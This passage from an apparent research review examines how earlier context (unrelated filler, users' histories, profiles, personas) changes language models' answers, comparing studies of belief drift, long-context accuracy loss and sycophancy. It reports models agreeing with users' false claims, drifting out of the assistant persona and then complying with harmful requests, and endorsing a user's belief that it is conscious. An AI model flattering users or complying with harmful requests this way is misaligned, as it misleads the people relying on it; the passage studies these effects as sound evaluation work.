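The same problem affects a study of recent chatbots, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). Geng, Chen and colleagues asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political questions, had them read political texts of up to 80,000 words, and asked again. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. When the models did their own web research, which left shorter excerpts in the context, the range was 1.7% to 10.8%. In a separate experiment on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after debating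 another model.

Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Geng and colleagues do not compare these figures with how often answers change on simple repetition, but they report that reading tended to move answers in the political direction of the text, which random changes alone would not explain.

To test whether specific arguments caused the changed answers, Geng and colleagues redacted the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question. On a set of ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and 83% to 90% after reading the redacted versions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than the relevant passages. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences. Apparently either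 the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to change the answers, and most of the length was unnecessary.

Each of those percentages comes from only about 30 answers. The redaction also left thousands of words of political writing in place, so the result doesn't show whether the text's content or its form changed the answers. A text of the same length about beekeeping would have been a better test. If answers changed as often after the beekeeping text, length or format would be the likely cause.

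### Drift away from the assistant persona

The inference account needs an independent measure of the situation or character that a context suggests. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a partial one for three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while answering. They then subtracted the average activations over the roles from the average for the model's normal behavior, which gave a direction in activation space. The model's position along this direction shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

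Other models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal assistant range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

Format and length can't explain the difference between subjects, since the conversations had the same format and similar limits on length. The content of the users' messages is a better explanation, although tone varied along with it. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature led to low positions on the axis, while technical questions and requests for checklists led to high ones. The most recent user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only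 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer.

The model may therefore drift because it responds mainly to the latest message and the messages become more intense as the conversation goes on, rather than because an effect builds up with every turn. If so, a neutral probe at the end of an emotional conversation would bring the model most of the way back. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B was playing a broker of inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back into the assistant range. It then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

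Position on the axis is also somewhat related to behavior. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then asked for something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant character, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role instruction was still in the context, however, so this doesn't show that a past conversation puts the model in a state that persists. An intervention provides better evidence of causation. When the researchers limited how far activations could move from the assistant end, harmful answers to role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

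The study's only evidence of sycophancy comes from individual cases. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious, and the model increasingly endorsed the user's theories. With the intervention, the model answered the same messages more cautiously. A handful of conversations is too few to show how often this happens. The users were also pushing for agreement, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of unrelated filler.

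### How far the comparison with people goes

Human and model priming are most alike in sentence structure. People and models both tend to reuse a recent structure, especially when the earlier sentence (the prime) is rare or shares words with the new one. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes two theories of the human effect. In one, a recent structure stays active for a short time. In the other, people learn from prediction errors, which would explain why rare primes have a stronger effect. A model's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so it can't learn from surprise in quite that way. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models picked up the pattern from text written by people who show it.

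Models and people differ in how they retain a prime. Someone who read a list of words five minutes ago has to rely on memory, but a model still has access to the exact words, however much text follows, as long as they fit in the context window. Ren and Wang found that the base models in their study gained as much from a repeated word after 15 intervening words as after one. People doing the same task also became faster with repetition, from 648 to 539 milliseconds, but gained less when more words came in between.

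A language model may not use all the text available to it equally. Priming in GPT2-large weakened after a few short sentences, and most of the chat models Ren and Wang tested also benefited less at longer distances. The text was still available in both cases, so the change must lie in how the models used it.

A cover story like the one in the professor study separates a prime from a test less effectively for a model than for a person, because the model receives both as parts of one text, and anything in that text can affect its answer. A new conversation removes the prime completely, provided the service stores no memory of the old one. Researchers can then run the same test on the same model with and without the prime and compare the results.

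## What length alone does to a model's abilities

Earlier text can make a model worse at a task. If the model no longer notices a user's error, it may accept the error even though it has not become more deferential.

A small loss of ability can make a model accept many more false claims. Suppose a model accepts 5% of the false claims it can recognize as false and 50% of those it can't. If it recognizes 90% of them with no earlier context, it accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% overall. If a long context lowers recognition to 80%, it accepts 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Acceptance has risen by almost half, though the two rates that describe the model's disposition haven't changed. At these rates, a 4-point fall in recognition would add 1.8 points, about as much as a user's own chat history added in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain their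 result, since technical filler of the same length lowered agreement.

Researchers can control for this by measuring accuracy in the same context without the user's claim. For example, if the user says after some text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the control puts the question "What is the capital of Australia?" after the same text. If acceptance of the claims rises while accuracy stays the same, a change in disposition is the more likely explanation. If accuracy also falls, researchers can compare acceptance only on facts the model gets right in both contexts, preferably asking each question several times because one correct answer may be luck.

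### Losses when the model can find the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. The problems were math word problems (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval) and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

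The reported losses range from 13.9% to 85%. The largest is for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on the sums fell from 96% to 11%, but its recitation score also fell by 17 points, so part of that loss may come from failing to find the evidence. Recitation fell much less in other cases. The same model lost 24.2 points on the exam questions while reciting 97% of them perfectly at both lengths, and Mistral 7B fell from 68% to 2% on the sums while its recitation score fell by one point. Recitation shows only that a model can find the evidence when told to look for it, and the model may not do so while solving the problem.

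To narrow down the cause, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace. They also masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all, while keeping the evidence and the question 30,000 positions apart. In a further version, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so that nothing separated the evidence from the question. The losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points, were these:

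| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, math problems | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programs | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, math problems | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
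| Mistral, exam questions | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Average | 40.6 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 13.7 |

Essay filler reduced performance more than whitespace did in every row of the table, so part of the loss came from the filler's content. Liu's small model showed the opposite pattern, so no single filler is the least harmful for every model. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise.

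The larger commercial models of the time held up better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, the only filler they received, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the math problems. But a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions and scored 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

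Du and colleagues reduced the losses by having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy on the math problems from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,250 tokens of essay filler. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a few points of the gain are probably unrelated to length. On a standard long-document test, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points.

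### Newer models and shorter reasoning

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found that 18 models became less accurate at answering a question about one sentence hidden in a text as the text got longer. Accuracy fell faster when the sentence and the question were less similar, and adding a single misleading sentence on the same topic lowered it further. The report comes from Chroma, which sells search tools for AI systems and so benefits if developers keep contexts short.

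Newer models reason at length before they answer, and irrelevant text appears to shorten this reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level math problems. All five models they tested lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and its average reasoning length fell from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens.

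Much of the missing reasoning was self-checking. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that an older Qwen model had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no filler in the context and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. With the filler, it also used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less than half as often. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the filler must have caused the difference. The model also gave the same partial solutions its highest confidence rating more often with the filler.

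These results make it harder to separate ability from disposition. A model that checks its own work less may also check users' claims less, and so accept more false claims that it could have caught. This would appear as a loss of ability under an accuracy control. That is the right result for testing whether the model treats users differently from other sources of error, but an evaluation that only measures how often the model confirms users' false claims should count these cases too.

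### Possible mechanisms

One candidate is attention dilution. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so every added token competes for a share. If an instruction gets a score of s and each of N other tokens gets a score of t, the weight on the instruction is:

weight = e^s / (e^s + N e^t)

When the score gap s − t is 5, the weight is about 0.60 for N = 100 and 0.015 for N = 10,000. Keeping it at 0.60 for the larger N would require a gap of about 9.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that, in general, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the length. Dilution is much weaker if the head scores the filler far below the instruction. With a gap of 12, the instruction would have a weight of 0.94 among 10,000 other tokens.

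In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model they had trained to pick the right document from a large collection. They restarted the position numbers at each document, so the distance to the question didn't grow with the collection. The right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. A version whose attention scores grew with the logarithm of the number of documents reached about 17% accuracy on the largest collection, so dilution caused at least part of the loss. However, many of the competing documents closely resembled the right one, so unrelated text, such as small talk before a question about taxes, should compete less.

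The distance between tokens may itself harm performance. Many models encode position by rotating each token's internal vectors through angles that depend on its place in the text, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that a change in distance alone can reverse which of two tokens gets the higher score. In its illustration, the word "country" attends more to "France" than to "chair" at one distance and less at another. The fast-rotating parts of the vectors cause these reversals, but the model also needs those parts to tell neighboring positions apart. Rescaling them without further training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 25 points, the largest gain among many tasks.

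Models also see few pairs of distant tokens in training. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) points out that a training text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of tokens that are one position apart and only one pair that is 2,047 apart. Short training texts add to the imbalance because they contain no distant pairs.

Masking eliminates dilution, because a masked token gets no attention weight, yet the losses were as large as with whitespace. Distance and scarce training remain possible causes, but masking can't separate them, since a distance may cause trouble because it was rare in training. Putting the evidence next to the question removes the distance between them but leaves 30,000 tokens of whitespace that can still take attention weight, and accuracy still fell. So neither dilution nor the distance between evidence and question can be the only cause.

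The effects of the two problems don't simply add up, either. Masking lowered scores by 26 points on average and whitespace before the evidence lowered them by 14, but whitespace between the evidence and the question, which involves both problems, lowered them by only 24. The two effects may overlap, or masking may itself lower scores because the models had presumably never trained on text with such a gap.

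These mechanisms don't imply that every long filler makes every model worse. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions about Korean spelling to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with Korean prose, English text, symbols or numbered lists. Not all models had trouble with the length, but some did much worse when the filler was English text.

### Filler that improves answers

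Adding meaningless text sometimes improves a model's answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes early tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler between the question and the answer than without it. But more recently, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from adding characters such as spaces, periods or dashes.

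*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models answering without any written reasoning, both with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. With the numbers, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Other models gained nothing, and on multiplication GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points and GLM-5 lost 3.0.

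The effect also depended on the filler. Some sequences lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the model saw no worked examples and raised it when ten examples came first. Lists of animals or fruits lowered the accuracy of a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 90% to nearly zero, largely because it stopped giving short answers. As with the Claude model's exam score, the drop is weak evidence of what the model could work out.

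*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal states of two open models. Adding filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Intermediate results appeared in the model's internal states at the filler positions, and transplanting those states from one problem into another moved the second problem's answer toward the first's. The model was apparently using the extra positions as working space. This can't be the whole explanation, because Baherwani and colleagues found one case where the gain persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question.

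Brauer and colleagues found no improvement when filler came before the question. This makes sense if filler serves as working space, because a model processes text in order and can't start on a question it hasn't reached. An earlier conversation also comes before the probe, so it shouldn't help in this way either. But padding placed after a user's claim may give the model extra room to check the claim, and an experimenter could then mistake better arithmetic for greater independence from the user.

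### False claims in very long documents

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured models' accuracy and their agreement with false claims in the same contexts. A program generated facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. Eliav presented them as bulleted sections, plain lines, prose or tables, in documents of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact. Others stated a wrong value and asked whether it was right, or asked for something the document didn't contain. Two of the five models could take the longest documents, and the other three were limited to 128,000 tokens.

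Recall was almost perfect up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, it depended on the layout, and the best layout varied by model. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of the recall questions correctly from plain lines and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines, answering 87% correctly. Longer documents in this experiment also contained more competing entries of the same kind, often with overlapping values.

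Agreement with false claims hardly changed and never exceeded 8.3% for any combination of model, layout and length. None of the 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts contained an invented fact. But the share of false-premise questions that the models declined to answer rose with length. It went from 0% at the shortest length to 90% at 128,000 tokens for Claude Haiku, and from 15% to 79% at 512,000 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other three models ended between 15% and 36%.

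In the calculation at the start of this section, the model accepted half of the false claims it failed to recognize. The models in Eliav's experiment mostly declined instead, so losing ability did not make them agree more. Declining may have been easier with invented star systems than it would be with a user's opinions or plans. Scoring only agreement would have shown almost no effect of length, while scoring only corrections would have shown a large one, so evaluators need to count refusals separately.

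At the context length where Claude Haiku declined 90% of the false-premise questions, it could still answer most recall questions in three of the four layouts, so poor recall doesn't fully explain the refusals. Being asked to confirm a value may have made it more cautious, or the false-premise questions may have concerned facts that were harder to find. An accuracy control that used the same facts would have settled this.

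Length can also affect refusals of harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), irrelevant padding changed how often AI agents refused harmful tasks, and one agent's refusal rate rose to nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of random text. By contrast, OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, though real conversations differ from padding in more than length.

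## Whether unrelated conversation makes models more agreeable

Three studies have put unrelated text before a probe and measured whether models then sided with the user more often. Jain and colleagues found increases of 5 to 15 percentage points in three models, no clear change in a fourth and a decrease of 9 points in a fifth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an average decrease of 1.5 points across 14 models. *The Behavioral Ratchet* (Prasad, 2026) reports increases of 4 to 11 points in three smaller models and changes between −2 and +3 points in three larger ones.

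The same kind of unrelated conversation made some models more sycophantic and others less. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) therefore generalizes too far when it infers that long sessions are riskier in themselves, citing Jain and colleagues for the claim that context can increase sycophancy independent of its content.

### Agreement after unrelated text

Participants in Jain and colleagues' study used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and wrote an average of 90 messages each. Their histories ranged from about 4,400 to 116,000 tokens, with a mean of 34,416. For each participant, the researchers also made filler of the same length with no real user's messages in it, by joining random conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues about facts and writing tasks. Five models then gave advice on ten everyday conflicts, in replies of at most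 75 words. In one conflict, the user has asked a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking because her hair keeps ending up in the food, and wants to know if that was wrong.

The table shows how often each model, given no context, failed to suggest any fault, and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

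| Model | No context (%) | Unrelated filler | Own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |

The average change after filler is +4.1 points, or +1.3 without Llama 4 Scout. Llama's figure is the least reliable because its output broke down after 55% of the fillers. It sometimes answered a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". Jain and colleagues removed those fillers by hand, leaving 17 of the 38, but milder damage may remain in the answers they kept. Under their scoring rule, a vague or confused answer raises the rate just as flattery does.

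GPT 5.1's decrease is as statistically reliable as the increases, with a standard error of 0.9 points. But these standard errors reflect differences between fillers and between answers, and are little help in predicting how the models would have done on a different set of ten conflicts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used far more probes but only one filler, a long technical conversation. The average rate of inappropriate agreement fell from about 21.6% to 20.1% when the filler was added. On a scale from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit endorsement), the average grade fell by 0.06. A regression that allowed for differences between models and between probes gave an odds ratio of 0.89 for adding the conversation, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.05, so the decrease is uncertain. But even the upper end of that interval would mean a rise of less than one percentage point,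 so a general increase as large as Gemini's or Llama's in the earlier study looks unlikely, at least for this text and length.

Prasad varied the length of the preceding conversation, filling between 0% and 100% of a 32,000-token context window before a user stated something wrong and asked the model to confirm it. Of the 115 probes, 100 concerned matters with a definite answer and 15 were debatable opinions. The neutral filler was about cooking and travel. A second filler showed the assistant agreeing with the user, and a third showed it correcting the user.

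The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters and, for Mixtral and DeepSeek, include only the parameters active for any one token.

| Model | No filler | Full window | Neutral filler | Agreeing filler | Correcting filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N (4) | 27.7 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 7B (7) | 13.1 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 15.6 |
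| Mixtral 8x7B (12) | 19.0 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 24B (24) | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (37) | 7.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 72B (72) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The full-window column apparently combines all three fillers, since each model's overall rate equals the plain average of its three filler rates, so it mixes the effect of length with those of agreement and correction. The neutral column is a better guide, although it averages over all lengths. Compared with no filler, neutral filler raised the rate by 8.5, 10.0 and 7.6 points in the three smaller models and changed it by +0.8, −1.7 and +1.2 points in the three larger ones.

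Prasad concludes that the effect of length shrinks as models get bigger, but this depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. The larger models rarely agreed with false claims to begin with, so their rates had less room to move. The odds of a sycophantic answer with a full window were 1.6 times the odds with an empty one in Gemma, 1.8 times in Qwen 7B, 1.3 in Mixtral, 1.7 in Mistral, 1.8 in Qwen 72B and 0.7 in DeepSeek. In relative terms, the largest model was affected as much as the smallest ones. Percentage points are the right measure for a company estimating how many bad answers to expect, but odds are probably better for comparing how sensitive models are to context.

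In Qwen 7B, the effect seems to depend more on whether there is any text before the probe than on how much there is. In a follow-up experiment with 3,786 trials, the model's rate jumped when the neutral filler went from nothing to 1% of the window, or roughly 330 tokens. At a full window the rate was about 21%, close to the average over all lengths. The jump didn't occur with the other two fillers.

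The study is a single-author preprint that builds each kind of filler from only ten pairs of messages, each repeated about six times in a full window. Real conversations are not that repetitive, and the repetition may encourage copying. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged all the answers, though a second judge agreed with it on 93.4% of a sample of 1,200.

A fourth study found no sign that unrelated text makes a model more agreeable, but it tested only a short text. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short descriptions of invented users. As a control, they gave one of the models, Qwen3 235B, a 136-word text about Washington, DC, before it replied to a user in a debate. A judge then compared each reply with one written without the text and picked the one that was more open to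 the user's view and less confident. If the text had no effect, the judge would pick the reply written with it half the time. The judge picked that reply 46.4% of the time when the user agreed with the model and 50.0% when the user disagreed. With a description of a user instead of the text, the figures were 78.5% and 84.5%.

The contrast between the two kinds of text is large and convincing. The null result for the control is weaker, because the test statistic for the 46.4% implies a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 58%. Openness also differs from agreement with a false claim, since a model can hedge more and still disagree. The control matched the length of Kelley and Riedl's profiles, as they needed it to, but at fewer than 200 tokens it doesn't test the effect of an hour of conversation.

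### How much the user adds

The own-history column in the table for Jain and colleagues isn't quite comparable with the filler column. Their regression for own histories has separate terms for gender and politics, so the main coefficient describes only the eight of 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, weighting the terms by the actual mix of participants gives averages over everyone of about +10.0 and +2.0 points.

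Gemini's rate therefore rose by about 10 points after a real person's history and by 9.2 after random conversations of the same length, so using a real person's history seems to have added almost nothing. GPT 5.1's rate hardly changed between no context and a real history, but random conversations lowered it by 8.8 points, so replacing them with a real history raised it by about 10.8. Without the random conversations as a control, GPT 5.1 would have appeared unaffected by a user's history.

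The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in the averages of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Inappropriate agreement decreased after technical filler but rose above the no-context level after personal conversation. A stranger's conversation raised it by 2.2 points over no context, slightly more than the user's own conversation did.

Replacing the technical filler with the user's own conversation raised the rate in 13 of the 14 models, with changes ranging from −0.4 to +10.5 points. Jain and colleagues did not compare users' own histories with strangers' histories, and their design hardly allows it. They wrote the ten conflicts so that any student could have asked about them, so any of the 38 histories could have belonged to the person asking.

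A little personal conversation had as much effect as a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also built contexts that alternated between personal and technical conversation, keeping the total at about 32,000 tokens. The table shows the change relative to purely technical filler.

| Share of personal conversation | Change (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | +3.8 | +3.5 to +4.2 |
| About 50% | +4.0 | +3.6 to +4.4 |
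| 100% | +3.2 | +2.8 to +3.5 |

Personal talk may work by establishing what kind of conversation this is, which takes only a few messages. If it worked by gradually building up a picture of the user, the effect would probably grow with the amount of personal talk. The study tested nothing between 0% and 10%, so it can't distinguish an effect that is complete at 10% from one that rises steeply before that. The personal messages were also spread through the context, which put some of them near the probe, where they may have more influence.

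Profiles had the largest effects in both studies even though they are short. Jain and colleagues had a model summarize each participant's personality in at most 20 sentences, and adding this profile to the prompt raised Gemini's rate by 45 points and Claude's by 33. But the prompt also told the model to use the personality traits in formulating its response. The study did not test this instruction alone or with a different person's profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile.

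Other evidence supports this. Kelley and Riedl added a randomly chosen user description to stories from the same online forum, without telling the models how to use it. The answers became more emotionally validating and more hedged. But a judge comparing how much responsibility the answers placed on the user picked the one written with the description 50.3% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. The difference wasn't significant for any of the nine models. Because the descriptions were random, this result is closest to the one for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' mismatched profile, which also had no significant effect.

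In that study, the average increase after a matched profile was 7.0 points, with a range from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The average is the best available estimate of the effect of accurate user information, and it is nearly five times the change after technical filler. It probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote each probe to suit the persona and synthetic personas state their preferences more plainly than real people do.

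### Carry-over from earlier answers

If an assistant's earlier answers affect its later ones, an assistant that has agreed ten times may be more likely to agree an eleventh time, whatever the subject.

Prasad has the most direct evidence. In all six models, agreeing filler led to more sycophancy than neutral filler, and correcting filler led to less. The gap between agreeing and correcting filler ranged from 3.5 points in Mistral to 16.1 in Gemma, and in every model it was larger than the change from an empty to a full context window. After agreeing filler, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about double those after correcting filler, or slightly more.

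For the three smaller models, the effect of neutral filler was much closer to that of agreeing filler than to that of correcting filler. In Mixtral, switching from neutral to agreeing filler added 1.3 points, while switching from neutral to correcting filler subtracted 13.0. This is possibly because the assistant never disagrees during a long chat about recipes and travel. If so, filler on a neutral subject still demonstrates a lack of disagreement, and some of the apparent effect of length in these models would come from that. The larger models don't show this asymmetry.

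Prasad's follow-up experiments show that the effect reverses easily, although he calls it a ratchet, a mechanism that turns only one way. He inserted corrections into conversations that filled half the context window. A single correction reduced sycophancy in the large models, while the small ones needed five to ten. In another experiment, he mixed agreeing and correcting exchanges in seven proportions. Sycophancy changed smoothly with the mix, and corrections in just 10% of the exchanges, or about four or five out of 40 to 50, gave strong protection.

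There are at least three possible explanations for this. The model may copy the form of its earlier answers, as base models do with repeated words. It may infer from the corrections that accuracy matters in the conversation. Or it may learn from them that the user is often wrong, which makes it reasonable to doubt the user's next claim. In that case, filler in which the assistant corrects the user isn't really filler, because it gives the model information about the user. An experimenter could test the last explanation by having the user paste in other people's claims for the assistant to correct. If the protection remained, it would have little to do with the user's record.

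*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that once sycophantic behavior had started, it persisted in 78.5% of cases. In these tests the user kept objecting to the answer to a single question, so the persistence could come from continued pressure or from the model staying consistent with what it had just said. Prasad's result goes further because the earlier exchanges were unrelated to the probe.

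Carry-over could also account for part of what the other two studies attribute to personal conversation. GPT 4.1 Mini wrote all the assistant's turns in the histories that Jain and colleagues collected, and it had the highest sycophancy rate of the five models without context. When Claude or Gemini received one of these histories, the earlier replies presented as its own came from a more agreeable model. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the assistant may likewise have been more supportive in the personal conversations than in the technical filler. Neither study varied the assistant's turns while holding the user's turns constant, so the size of this contribution is unknown.

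### Why the results differ

The effect of unrelated conversation probably depends on the kind of filler. UltraChat conversations include many writing tasks, where a good assistant does what the user asks. Mathematics and science questions have right and wrong answers, so they may instead suggest a tutor who corrects people. Prasad's small models were also sensitive to what the filler contained, as were the models of Bhattacharjee and colleagues when personal conversation replaced the technical text.

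The number of fillers also differs. Jain and colleagues used 38 with random contents, so one odd text is less likely to skew their averages than it is to skew a result from a single filler. Still, the kind of filler can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 received the same 38 UltraChat fillers, and one rose by 9 points while the other fell by 9.

Models therefore differ in how they respond, and averages over models can hide this. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model that both studies tested. It could have risen by 9.2 points in the later study too, if the other 13 models fell by 2.3 points on average. The two sets of results are less contradictory than their headlines suggest, and they may differ largely because each team tested a different set of models.

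Newer models might be less susceptible. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, was the one whose rate fell after filler. The rate also fell for DeepSeek V3.1, one of the newer models in Prasad's set. Two models are weak support for a trend, and newer models also tend to be more capable and to start from different rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested several generations, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so breaking down their filler result by release date would be a better test. Newer versions have since replaced many of the models in all three studies.

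Differences in starting rates partly explain how much models change, but not whether they become more or less agreeable. They account for much of the apparent effect of model size in Prasad's results. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the three models with the lowest rates before filler were Gemini (30%), Claude (36%) and GPT 5.1 (41%), and their rates changed by +9, −1 and −9 points, respectively.

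The task may matter more. Reasonable people can disagree about who was wrong in a quarrel, and a small change in tone can alter a model's answer, whereas a false factual claim is something the model can check. Kelley and Riedl found that the same user descriptions had opposite effects in different tasks. In debates, the descriptions made models more open to the user's position. When users asked for personal advice, answers given with a description accepted the user's framing of the problem more than answers given without one in only 26.8% of comparisons. On multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, the descriptions didn't systematically increase agreement with a wrong answer. The effect of filler might also change direction with the task.

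Existing data could partly test this. About a fifth of the probes Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote, about 660, concern moral and interpersonal matters. If the task explains the disagreement, unrelated filler should have raised agreement on these probes, or at least lowered it less than on factual ones.

The scoring rules differ as well, and the one in the advice study is sensitive to small changes in wording. One answer from GPT 5.1 said, "You weren't objectively 'wrong,' but you did miss a social cue." It counted as not sycophantic, but the same verdict without the second half would have counted as sycophantic. A 75-word limit leaves little room for such qualifications, and anything that makes a model's answers shorter or blander could raise the sycophancy rate without making the model more inclined to side with users. A graded scale would show whether the verdicts had moved. On the scale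 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the shift after technical filler was tiny and downward, so their yes-or-no measure isn't missing a substantial increase.

Models may also become more agreeable because they lose ability in long contexts. This explanation is most plausible for Llama 4 Scout, whose output often collapsed altogether, but the evidence for it in the other models is thin. Across 12 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.13) between changes in agreement and changes in accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. However, their contexts contained both a profile and the user's own conversation, and 12 models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship. Length alone does not necessarily increase agreement, which stayed low with the very long documents that Eliav used, though those documents contained no conversation and the questions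 were about them.

The two studies may also differ in whether the model reasoned at length before answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, so filler couldn't affect agreement by cutting that reasoning short, as it did on the mathematics problems of Rodionov and colleagues. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was reasoning in the advice study, filler may have cut short the part in which it considered the other person's side of the quarrel, but nobody has tested this.

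### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would use one model with both studies' materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it is still available, would answer both sets of probes (the advice scenarios and the validity-labeled claims) under three conditions: after UltraChat filler, after technical filler, and with no filler. Two judges would score every answer, one under each study's rule.

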